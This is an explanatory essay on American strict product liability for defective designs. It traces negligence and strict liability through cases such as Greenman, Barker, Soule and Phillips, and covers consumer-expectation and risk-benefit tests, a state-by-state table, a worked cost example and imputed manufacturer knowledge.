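# Strict Product Liability and Why a Manufacturer's Reasoning Is No Defence for a Design

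## Fault, defect and the move to strict liability

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for an injury the product caused. In the United States it belongs mainly to tort law, which covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay compensation for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care in making it. Where that rule extends to designs, the court judges the product the manufacturer sold, so the manufacturer cannot defend the design by showing that it deliberated carefully.

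In a tort claim, an injured person, the claimant (American courts say "plaintiff"), sues a defendant for damages, meaning money. The claimant has the burden of proof, which means persuading the judge or jury that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence on any element is evenly balanced, the claimant loses. For negligence, the ordinary claim based on carelessness, the law firm Reminger lists the elements as a duty, a breach of that duty, and damage that the breach proximately caused, which means closely enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. In a strict liability claim, the claimant must prove a defect instead of a breach. According to *Strict Liability in Tort Based on Defective Design* (1970), a comment in the Washington University Law Quarterly, a claimant who sues over a design in negligence must show an unreasonable danger that the manufacturer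 should have foreseen, while one who sues in strict liability must show that the design was defective. In both claims, the claimant must also prove that the design caused the injury and that the use was foreseeable.

### Negligence as an objective standard

Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. The standard is objective, so a defendant's honest opinion that he was being careful enough does not help him. The English case usually cited for this is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a hay rick near the edge of his land, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that the state of the hay could lead to a fire. His stock was insured, and when advised to take the rick down he said "he would chance it". He cut a kind of chimney through the hay, but the rick ignited, perhaps because of the chimney, and the fire destroyed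 his neighbour's cottages.

Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted in good faith and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not have to pay for the misfortune of lacking the highest order of intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected this test because each person's judgment differs, so it would provide no rule at all and make liability as variable "as the length of the foot of each individual". The jury had rightly measured Menlove against a man of ordinary prudence.

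A defendant also cannot escape liability by showing that it followed industry custom, the usual practice of others in its trade. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The masters of other tows had heard the weather forecast by radio and taken shelter. These two tugs had only their masters' private receiving sets, which were out of order, and just one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, still held the tugs liable. Common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, he wrote, but it is never the measure of it, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a useful device. The principle was easier to apply here because some operators did carry working sets, so Hand could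 say that they were right and the rest too slack.

Fifteen years later Hand gave the standard its best-known form. The barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Had he been aboard he could have called over two nearby tugs with pumps, which would have kept her afloat. Was the barge's owner careless in leaving her unattended? Hand's answer, for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), was that this depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

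B < P × L.

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand of a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000, so a reasonable owner would spend $400 to remove the risk but need not spend $3,000. Hand himself put no figure on any of his three terms. He concluded that an attendant should have been aboard during working hours because the January days were short and the harbour was crowded in wartime, and he left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

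### Strict liability and absolute liability

Strict liability removes this inquiry into care. *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, an online law-school text from Open Casebook, defines a strictly liable defendant as one who must pay even without having acted intentionally or failed to take reasonable care. The idea long predates mass-produced goods. Courts have long applied it to people who keep wild animals and to companies that blast with dynamite in residential areas, regardless of the skill they used.

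Absolute liability would go further than strict liability and make any injury enough. Judges have not always distinguished the two, and in 1995 an Illinois appeals court described strict liability as "sometimes called absolute liability". For products the difference is large, because a strictly liable manufacturer pays only when the claimant proves that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. William Prosser, the scholar who drafted the most influential American statement of the rule, worried about butter, drugs, whiskey and cars, all of which do harm even when nothing is wrong with them. If a heart patient's cholesterol rises from eating good butter, the butter has caused an injury but has no defect. In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp.* (1972), the Supreme Court of California relied on the requirements of defect and causation to explain why strict liability does not make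 the seller an insurer of all the harm its product does. It added that a manufacturer is not liable for a use it could not reasonably foresee, although a vehicle manufacturer must foresee collisions.

### From contract to tort

For much of the nineteenth century, an injured user often had no claim against a manufacturer, even a careless one. The obstacle was privity, the rule that only the parties to a contract could sue over a failure to perform it properly. In *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842, the driver of a mail coach was injured when it broke down. He could not sue the contractor who had agreed to keep the coach in repair, because that agreement was with the postmaster-general. New York's courts allowed an exception for things dangerous in themselves, such as a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, that a dealer had labelled as extract of dandelion.

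New York's highest court brought the motor car within that exception in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer and was hurt when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not tested it. The supplier had already sent Buick eighty thousand other wheels, none of which had proved to have defective wood. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care, with or without a contract, if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made and people other than the buyer will use it without further tests. He wrote that the law itself imposed this duty and that Buick could not pass it to the wheel's maker. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, arguing that at eight miles an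 hour the bad wheel was no more dangerous than the same wheel on a carriage, and that a carriage maker would not have owed a duty to a stranger.

MacPherson still had to prove carelessness, and he could because there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the bad wood. Claimants without such evidence had two other routes. One was *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from a kind of accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. The other was warranty, a promise about the goods that the seller makes or the law implies. A warranty claim needed no proof of fault, but it was subject to rules that merchants had developed for dealing with one another.

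Those rules nearly defeated William Greenman's claim. His wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. Two years later he was turning a large piece of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that the set screws were inadequate, so that normal vibration loosened the parts holding the wood, and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer. The manufacturer appealed, arguing that he had given notice of his warranty claim too late, about ten and a half months after the injury.

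In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), the Supreme Court of California refused to apply the notice rule to a consumer suing a company he had never dealt with. Justice Roger Traynor also held that Greenman had not needed a warranty. He wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it puts an article on the market knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in it injures someone. Traynor had argued for such a rule since 1944, when he wrote a separate opinion in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* The rule was meant to place the cost of injuries from defective products on the companies that market them, which sales law did only "fitfully at best". Greenman could prove an express warranty only because he had read the brochure and relied on it; a user who had never seen it would have had a weaker claim for the same head injury. The court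 also thought the evidence could support a finding of negligence, so Greenman may well have been able to win without the strict liability rule for products that his case established.

Two years later the rule appeared in section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A Restatement is a systematic summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. According to Open Casebook, Restatements are not themselves law, though judges generally find them persuasive and sometimes adopt their rules. The American Law Institute (2025) says they reflect the law as it stands or as it "might appropriately be stated by a court". Section 402A did the latter, since it matched the law of only a limited number of states when it was published, as the Supreme Court of California later observed. By 1972 a substantial majority had adopted its basic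 position.

The section covers anyone in the business of selling a product who sells it "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". If the product reaches the user without substantial change, the seller is liable for the resulting physical harm, even if it "exercised all possible care" and even if the injured person never bought anything from it. California's judges soon held in *Cronin* that a claimant need not prove the product "unreasonably dangerous" as well as defective, because the phrase "rings of negligence" and would restore the burden that *Greenman* had removed.

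Tort law is mostly state law, and some states never adopted strict product liability or later abandoned it. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Chapter 99B. Products Liability* has provided since 1995 that "there shall be no strict liability in tort in product liability actions". A claimant there who challenges a design must prove that the manufacturer acted unreasonably.

### Three kinds of defect

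How strict the liability is depends on what is wrong with the product. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its intended design. In *Cronin*, the defect was in an aluminium hasp that held the bread trays in place behind the driver of a delivery van. When the van went into a ditch, the hasp broke and the loaded trays threw the driver through the windscreen. An expert called the hasp "just a very, very bad piece of metal", full of holes and cracks.

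A design defect is a danger in the intended design, so every unit shares it. The standard early example is *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.*, the 1970 California case that prompted the law review comment on defective design. A paydozer, a heavy earth-moving machine, struck and killed a man. Hough had built the machine as intended, but its structure kept the operator from seeing a six-foot-tall person anywhere in a 48-by-20-foot area behind it. Rear-view mirrors would have fixed the problem.

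The third category is inadequate warnings, where the complaint is that the user did not learn of a danger or how to avoid it. An early New York case involved bottles of aerated water, charged under such pressure that a sudden change of temperature could burst them. The courts held that the seller had to take care either to warn users or to keep the bottles from bursting in ordinary use.

Strict liability is easy to apply to a manufacturing defect because the manufacturer has supplied the standard. The court compares the broken unit with the design, or with sound units from the same line, and it does not matter how the flaw got past the inspectors. In *Cronin*, the van's seller argued that nobody had shown any accepted standard for hasps. The court replied that the hasp was meant to hold the trays during foreseeable movements of the van and had failed to do so.

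No such comparison is possible for a design. Every paydozer matched its drawings, so the court needed a standard from outside the factory, and the obvious one is to weigh the danger of the blind spot against the cost and trouble of fitting mirrors. This is very close to Hand's comparison of B with P × L. If judging a design means asking whether a precaution was worth its cost, a critic can fairly say that strict liability for designs is negligence under another name. Prosser estimated in 1960 that not one case in a hundred against a manufacturer would succeed in strict liability and fail in negligence, a remark that *Strict Liability in Tort Based on Defective Design* calls hyperbole. A finding against a design also has greater consequences than a finding against a single bad hasp, because it puts the manufacturer's whole output of that product in question.

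California's judges knew of these difficulties and applied the strict rule to designs anyway. In *Pike* they reasoned that a badly designed machine can be just as dangerous as a badly built one. They added a practical reason in *Cronin*. A part may fail because a worker welded it poorly, or because a designer trying to save money chose a cheap metal that is hard to weld. If the law treated bad welding more strictly than bad design, the parties would fight over which had caused the failure, and a claimant holding the broken part might be unable to tell. This seems a good argument against two separate regimes, but it does not supply the missing standard, so courts had to develop tests for a defective design.

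Since then the law on designs and warnings has moved back towards negligence in much of the country, as Open Casebook recounts. In Indiana, under *Ind. Code § 34-20-2-2* (Counsel Stack's 2026 edition), a seller's reasonable care is no defence for a manufacturing defect, but a claimant who attacks a design or a warning must prove a lack of reasonable care. If the family in *Pike* sued in Indiana today, they would have to show that Hough had been careless in designing the paydozer, whereas in California they would have to show that it was defective.

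## What makes a design defective

Every unit of a badly designed product matches its drawings, so American courts needed another standard, and they turned first to what the buyer expects. Arnold's *Rethinking Design Defect Law* traces this approach to section 402A of the Restatement (Second), which treated a product as defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works well for an exploding soda bottle but less well for a design, because, as the torts scholar John Wade pointed out in 1973, the consumer often "would have no idea how safe the product could be made".

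### The two tests in *Barker*

California's test for a defective design came from an accident in August 1970 on a building site at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a machine of about 17,000 pounds that could raise 5,000 pounds to a height of 32 feet. He had run it only a few times. The regular operator had called in sick, and later testified that he did so because the day's lifts frightened him. The ground sloped sharply, and the regular operator had told his supervisor that the job needed a crane. Barker was raising a load of lumber towards the second storey when he felt a vibration. His co-workers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away.

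Barker's main expert said that the loader was too narrow to be stable at that height and needed outriggers, mechanical arms that reach out from the sides and rest on the ground. It also had no roll bar or seat belts, so Barker could not safely stay in the cab. Other witnesses criticised the load-levelling lever, which had no automatic lock and sat between the operator's legs, where he could easily knock it. The manufacturer, Lull, disputed each point. No competing loader with a similar reach had outriggers, though one company offered them as an option on a taller model. Lull also argued that the machine was too bulky to roll right over and that seat belts would have slowed an operator who needed to get out. The jury found for the defendants by ten votes to two.

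In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, the trial judge told the jurors that liability depended on whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". Acting Chief Justice Tobriner (1978), writing for the Supreme Court of California, found two errors in this instruction. Jurors might have thought that Lull never intended a near-beginner to operate the loader, although this was foreseeable. They might also have read "unreasonably dangerous" as excusing any product that was no more dangerous than consumers expected, which is what section 402A's drafters had meant by the phrase. Tobriner thought consumer expectations should be a "floor" for the manufacturer's responsibility, not the "ceiling" that the drafters had made them.

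He replaced the instruction with two tests, and a claimant can win on either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The claimant can often prove this from the circumstances of the accident, even when nobody can identify the part that failed.

Under the risk-benefit test, a design that satisfies consumers is still defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Tobriner listed five factors for the jury to consider, among others:

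- how serious the danger is
- how likely it is to occur
- whether a safer alternative design is mechanically feasible
- what the improved design would cost
- what disadvantages the alternative would have for the product and the consumer.

According to Open Casebook, the consumer expectations test for design defects comes from warranty law and the risk-utility test comes from negligence. A product can pass one test and fail the other.

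An association of claimants' lawyers objected to the second test, arguing that any weighing of factors would bring back the burden that *Cronin* had lifted from injured people. Tobriner replied that the jury often cannot avoid weighing. In an earlier case, a car had exploded in a collision, and the passenger blamed the vulnerable position of its fuel tank at the rear. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but caused more injuries in other, more common kinds of crash. A jury that considered only the accident before it could therefore find the safer design defective.

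Tobriner also moved the burden of proof. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant has to show that the design proximately caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. He reasoned that the cost and feasibility of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer", and that strict liability was supposed to spare claimants this kind of proof. The manufacturer has to persuade the jury, not just produce some evidence, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Barker would have to connect his injury to, say, the missing outriggers, and Lull would have to show that the loader was better without them. The court reversed the judgment without deciding that question, because the faulty jury instruction might have affected the verdict.

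Manufacturers disliked the change. In *Design Liability and State of the Art* (1981), Hans-Viggo von Hülsen, who headed Volkswagen's foreign legal section, called it inappropriate because a successful challenge to a design has severe financial consequences for a whole product line. At the time, only Alaska appeared to have followed California. Hawaii did so later, while Tennessee adopted both tests but left the burden of proof with the claimant. Von Hülsen was right about the stakes, but high stakes are a reason to decide the question accurately. They do not settle who should lose when the evidence is evenly balanced, and on that point Tobriner's argument about who holds the evidence seems better.

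### The limit in *Soule*

The standard California jury instruction soon included both tests, and judges gave it even when jurors could hardly have had any expectations. In January 1984 a skidding Datsun struck Terri Soule's Camaro near the left front wheel. A bracket tore loose, the wheel collapsed backwards, and the floor crumpled up towards her feet. Both her ankles broke. She blamed a weak weld and a frame that did nothing to stop the wheel after the bracket tore loose. Her experts pointed to the Ford Mustang, whose frame helped stop a wheel from collapsing backwards. General Motors replied that the Mustang's layout was not clearly safer in every kind of crash and that the collision alone would have broken her ankles. The jury heard both tests and awarded her $1.65 million.

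Justice Baxter (1994), in *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, held that the jury should not have been given the consumer-expectations test. Drivers expect that a car will not explode at a stoplight, or roll over and catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. But they do not know from ordinary experience how a frame and suspension should behave in an oblique impact, and in this case the experts could not agree whether the cars were closing at 30 miles per hour or 70. The test applies only where users' everyday experience is enough to show that the design fell below minimum assumptions about safety; otherwise the jury must weigh the design's risks and benefits.

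Where the consumer-expectations test applies, the manufacturer cannot use expert testimony on the merits of the design to answer it, and neither side can call an expert to say what consumers expect if that is common knowledge. General Motors had asked the court to abolish the test as "unworkable, amorphic, fleeting", but the court refused. It let Soule keep her award because the lawyers had spent almost the whole trial arguing over risks and benefits anyway.

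The consumer expectation test can apply even to a complicated product such as a city bus. When a sharp turn threw a bus passenger named Campbell from her seat, she needed only her own testimony and photographs showing that there was no grab bar within reach, because jurors know about buses. The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) surveys later rulings on when the test applies. Courts have applied it to the placing of warning lights on a forklift and to a driver's seat that collapsed backwards in a collision. They have refused to apply it to a rare side effect of a drug, to tyre treads that separate, and to the strength of a car roof in a rollover. They have disagreed about air bags that inflate in minor collisions. According to Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, which sets out California's model jury instruction, the judge first decides whether the test can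 apply, and in a doubtful case may leave that question to the jury.

### Reasonable alternative design

The American Law Institute went further than California in its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), which gave designs their own rule in section 2(b). A design is defective when the seller could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and omitting that alternative "renders the product not reasonably safe". The claimant normally has to prove all of this, including the alternative, whereas under *Barker* the manufacturer has to justify the design it chose. Many critics regard section 2(b) as effectively a negligence test.

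Under this rule, consumer expectations no longer decide whether a design is defective. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that the official comments treat them as one important factor in judging whether the seller should have adopted the alternative. The claimant must also do more than name a feature that would have prevented the accident. The model jury charge of the New Jersey Courts describes the alternative as "practical, feasible, and safer overall". Lull's argument about seat belts concerned overall safety, since a belt that holds an operator in the cab during a rollover may also trap him there when he needs to jump.

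*Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, by Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the new Restatement, defends requiring claimants to prove a safer alternative design as the majority position in American case law. It adds that claimants must meet this requirement in most design cases but not all, and that consumer expectations cannot work as a test on their own. Some courts had already rejected the requirement. In *Rahmig v. Mosley Machinery Co.* (1987), the Nebraska Supreme Court refused to impose it because it would restore "the exact burden to be avoided by the doctrine of strict ...".

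The disagreement may matter less at trial than these positions suggest. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) cites a survey of states that use only the consumer-expectations test, where claimants almost always showed the jury an alternative design even though they did not have to. This is not surprising, since anyone who calls a design too dangerous will soon have to say what it is more dangerous than. Requiring an alternative design hurts claimants most when they cannot pay an engineer to develop one, or when the case ends before trial because there isn't one.

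### How the states divide

Clune also sorted the fifty states and the District of Columbia by the test they apply to designs.

| Test for a design | Where it applied in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Consumer expectations, but the claimant must also show an alternative design | Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota, Utah, Virginia, Wyoming |
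| Consumer expectations, with risk-benefit evidence where everyday knowledge is not enough | Connecticut, Oregon |
| Risk-benefit, and the claimant must show an alternative design | Alabama, District of Columbia, Georgia, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina, Texas, West Virginia, Wisconsin |
| Other standards that amount to risk-benefit | Delaware, Montana, New Hampshire, New Mexico |
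| Either test or both | Alaska, Hawaii, New York, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Washington |
| One test or the other, depending on the kind of case | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Maryland, New Jersey |
| No single fixed test | Illinois, Missouri |

On these figures, 23 of the 51 jurisdictions, slightly less than half, require an alternative design as a general rule. Whether Henderson and Twerski's claim of a majority still holds depends on how one counts places such as Connecticut, where the courts require an alternative design in almost every case. The table covers only the test, not how strict the liability is, so it includes North Carolina and Indiana, which require proof of carelessness.

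The choice of test can decide a case. A claimant whose car roof caved in during a rollover can rely on consumer expectations in Nevada but not in California. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo* (2017), the Nevada Supreme Court let the jury hear experts on the roof's strength to help it decide what a reasonable consumer would expect. Ford had argued that no consumer has expectations about a roof's strength-to-weight ratio, but the court thought jurors could handle unfamiliar technical evidence, as they do in other kinds of case.

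Arizona's place in the table is already out of date. In December 2019 the driver of a Toyota 4Runner fell asleep, drifted over the centre line and hit Shawn and Tanya Maywald's vehicle. The Maywalds claimed that the 4Runner was defective because it had no lane-departure warning. Justice Beene (2026), in *Maywald v. Toyota*, held for the Arizona Supreme Court that a claimant must separately prove that the product was defective and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. California had rejected this double burden in *Cronin*. The Maywalds failed to prove a defect because the 4Runner was safe for ordinary use, which does not include driving while asleep.

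Beene said that Arizona juries must in future weigh the risks and benefits of the design as the manufacturer sold it, and may use evidence about an alternative only as an aid. Otherwise, he wrote, manufacturers would essentially have to fit every feasible safety feature or risk liability. That seems to overstate the danger. A jury that compares a design with an alternative should find the design defective only if the missing feature was worth more than it cost, and many feasible features are not worth their cost.

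### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A company sells a cutting machine with no guard over the blade. Over the life of the product line, guards would cost $2 million and would prevent injuries worth $4 million. They would also slow the customers' work, at a cost of $1.5 million. In terms of *Barker*'s factors, the $4 million combines the seriousness and the likelihood of the danger, the $2 million is the cost of the improved design, and the $1.5 million is its disadvantage to the user. Nobody disputes that a guard is feasible. The design without one is defective if

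cost of the guard + loss of usefulness < injuries prevented.

The left side comes to $3.5 million, which is less than $4 million, so the design is defective. If the slowdown costs $2.5 million instead, the left side rises to $4.5 million and the design is not defective. The result changes when the slowdown costs $2 million.

Suppose the experts disagree about the cost of the slowdown, and the jury thinks it just as likely to be under $2 million as over. The manufacturer loses under *Barker*, which requires it to prove that the machine is better without the guard, but wins under section 2(b), which requires the claimant to prove that the machine is worse without it.

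The guard must also make the machine safer overall. In the earlier example with the $1.5 million slowdown, if scraps of material jammed behind the guard and clearing them caused $600,000 of new injuries, the guard would reduce injury costs by only $3.4 million. That is less than the $3.5 million the guard costs, so the manufacturer would be right to leave it off.

These calculations concern the guard alone. A broader calculation would compare the machine's total benefit to its users with all the injuries it causes. A machine worth $50 million to its users that causes $10 million of injuries would pass, even if a ten-dollar guard could prevent every one of those injuries. *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, a national survey of appeal decisions, found that judges usually describe the test in this broad way, although juries ordinarily decide a "microbalance" of the costs and benefits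 of the particular feature. The narrow version must be the right one, because most products that people buy are worth more than the harm they do and would pass the broad test.

The wording of *Maywald* comes close to the broad version, but an Arizona jury may still consider whether the manufacturer could have removed the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive. That factor comes from a list the court approved in *Dart v. Wiebe Manufacturing* (1985), a case about a worker who lost an arm to an industrial paper shredder that had no safety guards.

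Real juries have to weigh the loss of an arm against a slower production line, often without a price for either. Masterman and Viscusi regard the consumer-expectations test as impossible to apply predictably, and they think courts also struggle to apply the risk-benefit test's several factors consistently.

### Obvious, inherent and unfamiliar dangers

Under section 402A's original test, the obvious danger of an open blade would protect the manufacturer, because the machine is exactly as dangerous as it looks. California rejected that result in *Luque v. McLean* (1972), where the court held that a jury could find a power mower defective even though its unguarded hole was in plain view. Under the risk-benefit test, an obvious danger counts in the manufacturer's favour only to the extent that it leads people to take care. The $4 million in the example already allows for that care, since it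 covers the injuries that happen even though everyone can see the blade.

A sharp kitchen knife passes both tests. People expect it to cut them if they are careless, and blunting the blade to remove the danger would make the knife useless. A claimant could still challenge another feature, such as a handle that becomes slippery when wet, because a better handle would leave the blade just as sharp. *Barker* left open whether a product can be defective if it carries a substantial risk and nobody can make it safer. Justice Traynor, who wrote *Greenman*, had once suggested that there might be liability for "products whose norm is danger". Even on that view, the knife's maker would not be liable, because the knife is so useful. The maker of a dangerous novelty of little use might be, although under section 2(b) the maker would usually not be liable because there is no alternative design.

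The consumer-expectations test is hardest to apply to new products. In *Jauregui v. Paccar Inc* (2026), a Ninth Circuit appeal under Arizona law, the claimant had not established what consumers would expect of an advanced driver-assistance system. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case about seat belts, which people learn about as children and use every day. Expectations develop over time, and in 1995 a California court called air bags commonplace. But the test is least helpful to a product's first users, who have little experience of its dangers.

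Some failures are so strange that jurors need no experience with the product to judge them. In a 1985 California case, a dockboard, a spring-loaded plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart hours after a forklift hit it. The appeal court held that even a juror who had never seen a dockboard could decide that, whatever users expected of one, "it certainly wasn't that".

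Mallory Harcourt hoped a jury would think the same about her Tesla. In December 2018, four days after buying a Model X, she left the key fob inside with two doors open while she went to change her son's nappy in the garage. The boy, who was two and a half, climbed in. The car had no start button, so with the fob inside he needed only to press the brake, move the gear stalk and press the accelerator. The car pinned his mother, who was eight and a half months pregnant, against a wall and fractured her leg and pelvis. Her daughter was born unharmed about a week later.

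At trial Harcourt gave up the risk-benefit test and relied on consumer expectations alone. The judge ended the case before it reached the jury, and the California Court of Appeal agreed. The court reasoned that nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, nearly every product that hurt someone would be defective. It accepted that people may well expect a two-year-old to be unable to drive a car, but it found that consumers had no settled assumptions about how a car should guard against a toddler at the controls, least of all a car as unusual as the Tesla Model X. The trial judge had said that Harcourt "may be right" that the Model X was defective. Under the risk-benefit test, Tesla would have had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers once Harcourt had shown that the design caused her injuries.

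## What the manufacturer is assumed to know

In negligence, a jury weighing a design's dangers against its benefits counts only the dangers the manufacturer knew about or should have discovered. If strict liability used the same rule, a manufacturer could defend a dangerous design by showing that it had reasonably failed to notice the danger. To prevent this, several American courts in the 1970s imputed knowledge to the manufacturer. The court assumes that the manufacturer knew of the danger, whether or not it did, and the jury decides whether a reasonable manufacturer with that knowledge would still have sold the product.

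### The sander in *Phillips*

The standard example is the Oregon Supreme Court's *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Company* (1974). Homer Phillips worked for Pope and Talbot, where he fed sheets of fibreboard into a sanding machine made by Kimwood. Its six sanding belts ran against the sheets' direction of travel. Powered rollers underneath carried each sheet forward, and sprung rollers on top pressed down on it to stop the belts throwing it back out. When a faulty press produced a batch of extra-thick sheets, the crew raised the top half of the sander to make room for them. A thin sheet had got into the batch. The top rollers could not grip it firmly enough, and the machine threw it back into Phillips's abdomen.

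A row of metal teeth would have stopped the machine from throwing thin sheets back. The teeth, pointing in the direction the sheets travelled, would press lightly on a sheet going forward and dig into one that started to come back. Phillips presented evidence that Kimwood could have fitted them at fairly small expense, and that it already put such a device on smaller sanders that workers usually fed by hand. After the accident, Pope and Talbot installed teeth itself. The machine then stopped throwing thin sheets back and worked as efficiently as before.

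Kimwood replied that it had built this model for use with an automatic feeder, which Pope and Talbot had chosen not to buy. But a Kimwood employee had inspected the installation and seen workers feeding the machine by hand, and nobody testified that he had warned them about flying sheets.

The trial judge decided the case for Kimwood without sending it to the jury. Justice Holman, writing for the Oregon Supreme Court, ordered a new trial. He wrote that strict liability needs some limit to keep it from becoming absolute liability, and he set that limit by asking whether someone who knew of the danger would have been careless to sell the product. A jury could find that a reasonable manufacturer, knowing that workers would feed this sander by hand and that it threw back thin sheets when set for thick ones, would have warned Pope and Talbot to use an automatic feeder or a safety device. Because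 the missing warning was enough to send the case back, Holman did not decide whether a sander without teeth would still have been defective if Kimwood had given a warning.

Holman took the test from two legal scholars, John Wade and Page Keeton. Wade set out his version in a 1973 article that *Tribute to John Wade* (1995) describes as perhaps the most widely cited ever published in the Mississippi Law Journal. Vargo's 1977 survey, *Products Liability in Indiana*, contrasted Wade and Keeton's formula, which a judge could give to a jury, with *Cronin*, which had left California without a standard.

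The formula uses the vocabulary of negligence, and Holman expected readers to object. He answered that the test, though it appears to judge the seller's conduct, is really "a characterization of the product by a jury". The reasonable seller in the test is imaginary and is assumed to know about the thin sheets. If that person would not have sold the sander as it was, the sander was too dangerous to sell. This finding does not establish what Kimwood's engineers knew or how carefully they had thought. Holman wrote that a designer could act entirely reasonably on the information he had and still produce something more dangerous than strict liability allows.

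A seller who knows of a danger may still reasonably sell the product, so imputed knowledge does not amount to absolute liability. *Phillips* gives three examples: the injury may be so freakish and unlikely that no sensible seller would act on it, the change needed to prevent it may spoil a very useful product, or that change may make the product too expensive for anyone to buy.

Imputing knowledge of a danger changes little when the manufacturer plainly knew of it. Another worker was hurt by a sheet from the same type of sander in 1971, and the Oregon Supreme Court ruled on his case in *Harding v. Kimwood Corporation* (1976). Kimwood's chief engineer admitted that boards had been kicking out of high-speed sanders since 1961 and that the industry had been trying to solve the problem. The sander cost more than $100,000 and automatic feeders cost $15,000 to $27,000, but a device to stop boards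 flying back cost about $200. The court held that this evidence could support findings of both negligence and defect. It added that the strict liability claim would survive even if Kimwood had no reason to know of the danger, because the test imputes the knowledge "regardless of whether such knowledge was actually possessed".

### Oregon law today

Oregon has since abandoned the test that its own court made famous. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *When seller or lessor of product liable* (1979) adopts the rule of section 402A and directs judges to interpret it in line with the Restatement's comments a to m, which contain the consumer-expectations test.

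The Oregon Supreme Court made the effect on *Phillips* clear in *McCathern v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2001). Linda McCathern was a passenger in a 1994 Toyota 4Runner when an oncoming vehicle veered into its lane. The driver swerved at about 50 miles per hour, the 4Runner rolled over, and the roof collapsed above McCathern's seat. A jury awarded her $7.65 million. The court upheld the award and held that the legislature had chosen the consumer's perspective and excluded the manufacturer's, so Oregon judges may no longer give juries the *Phillips* instruction. Evidence about risks, benefits and alternative designs is still admissible, and sometimes necessary, but only to show what consumers expect. According to an annotation to the Oregon Revised Statutes, a state appeal court followed this ruling in 2021.

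*McCathern* described the *Phillips* test as directing jurors to the manufacturer's motives for selling the product. That seems unfair to Holman, whose test concerned a hypothetical seller, not Kimwood's actual motives. This description probably made no difference in the case, because Toyota conceded throughout the trial that it knew the 1994 model could roll over on flat, dry pavement.

The statute probably also overrode Holman's holding that a seller could be strictly liable for leaving out a warning even if it had no reason to know of the danger. Comment j, one of the comments that Oregon judges must now follow, requires a warning about a dangerous ingredient only if the seller knew of the danger or should have discovered it with reasonable skill and foresight.

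### Four states of knowledge

Outside Oregon, imputed knowledge remained important, but judges disagreed about how much to impute. *Strict Products Liability and Design Defects in Arizona*, a 1984 paper by Roger Henderson of the University of Arizona (not the Henderson who co-drafted the later Restatement), gives an example of the difficulty. A company tests a new miracle drug as diligently as possible and meets every government standard. The drug works wonderfully, but ten years later scientists discover that it causes blindness under certain conditions. Had the company known of this side effect, it could have removed it with the methods available when it made the drug.

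Changing the facts a little separates four states of knowledge:

- What the firm knew: its staff had read letters from doctors whose patients were going blind.
- What the firm should have known: doctors had published such cases in journals that a competent drug company would read, but this company had not read them.
- What anyone could have known at the time of sale: nobody had noticed the effect, but a test that laboratories could already perform would have revealed it.
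- What is known at trial: no test available at the time of sale would have revealed the effect, which scientists discovered only later.

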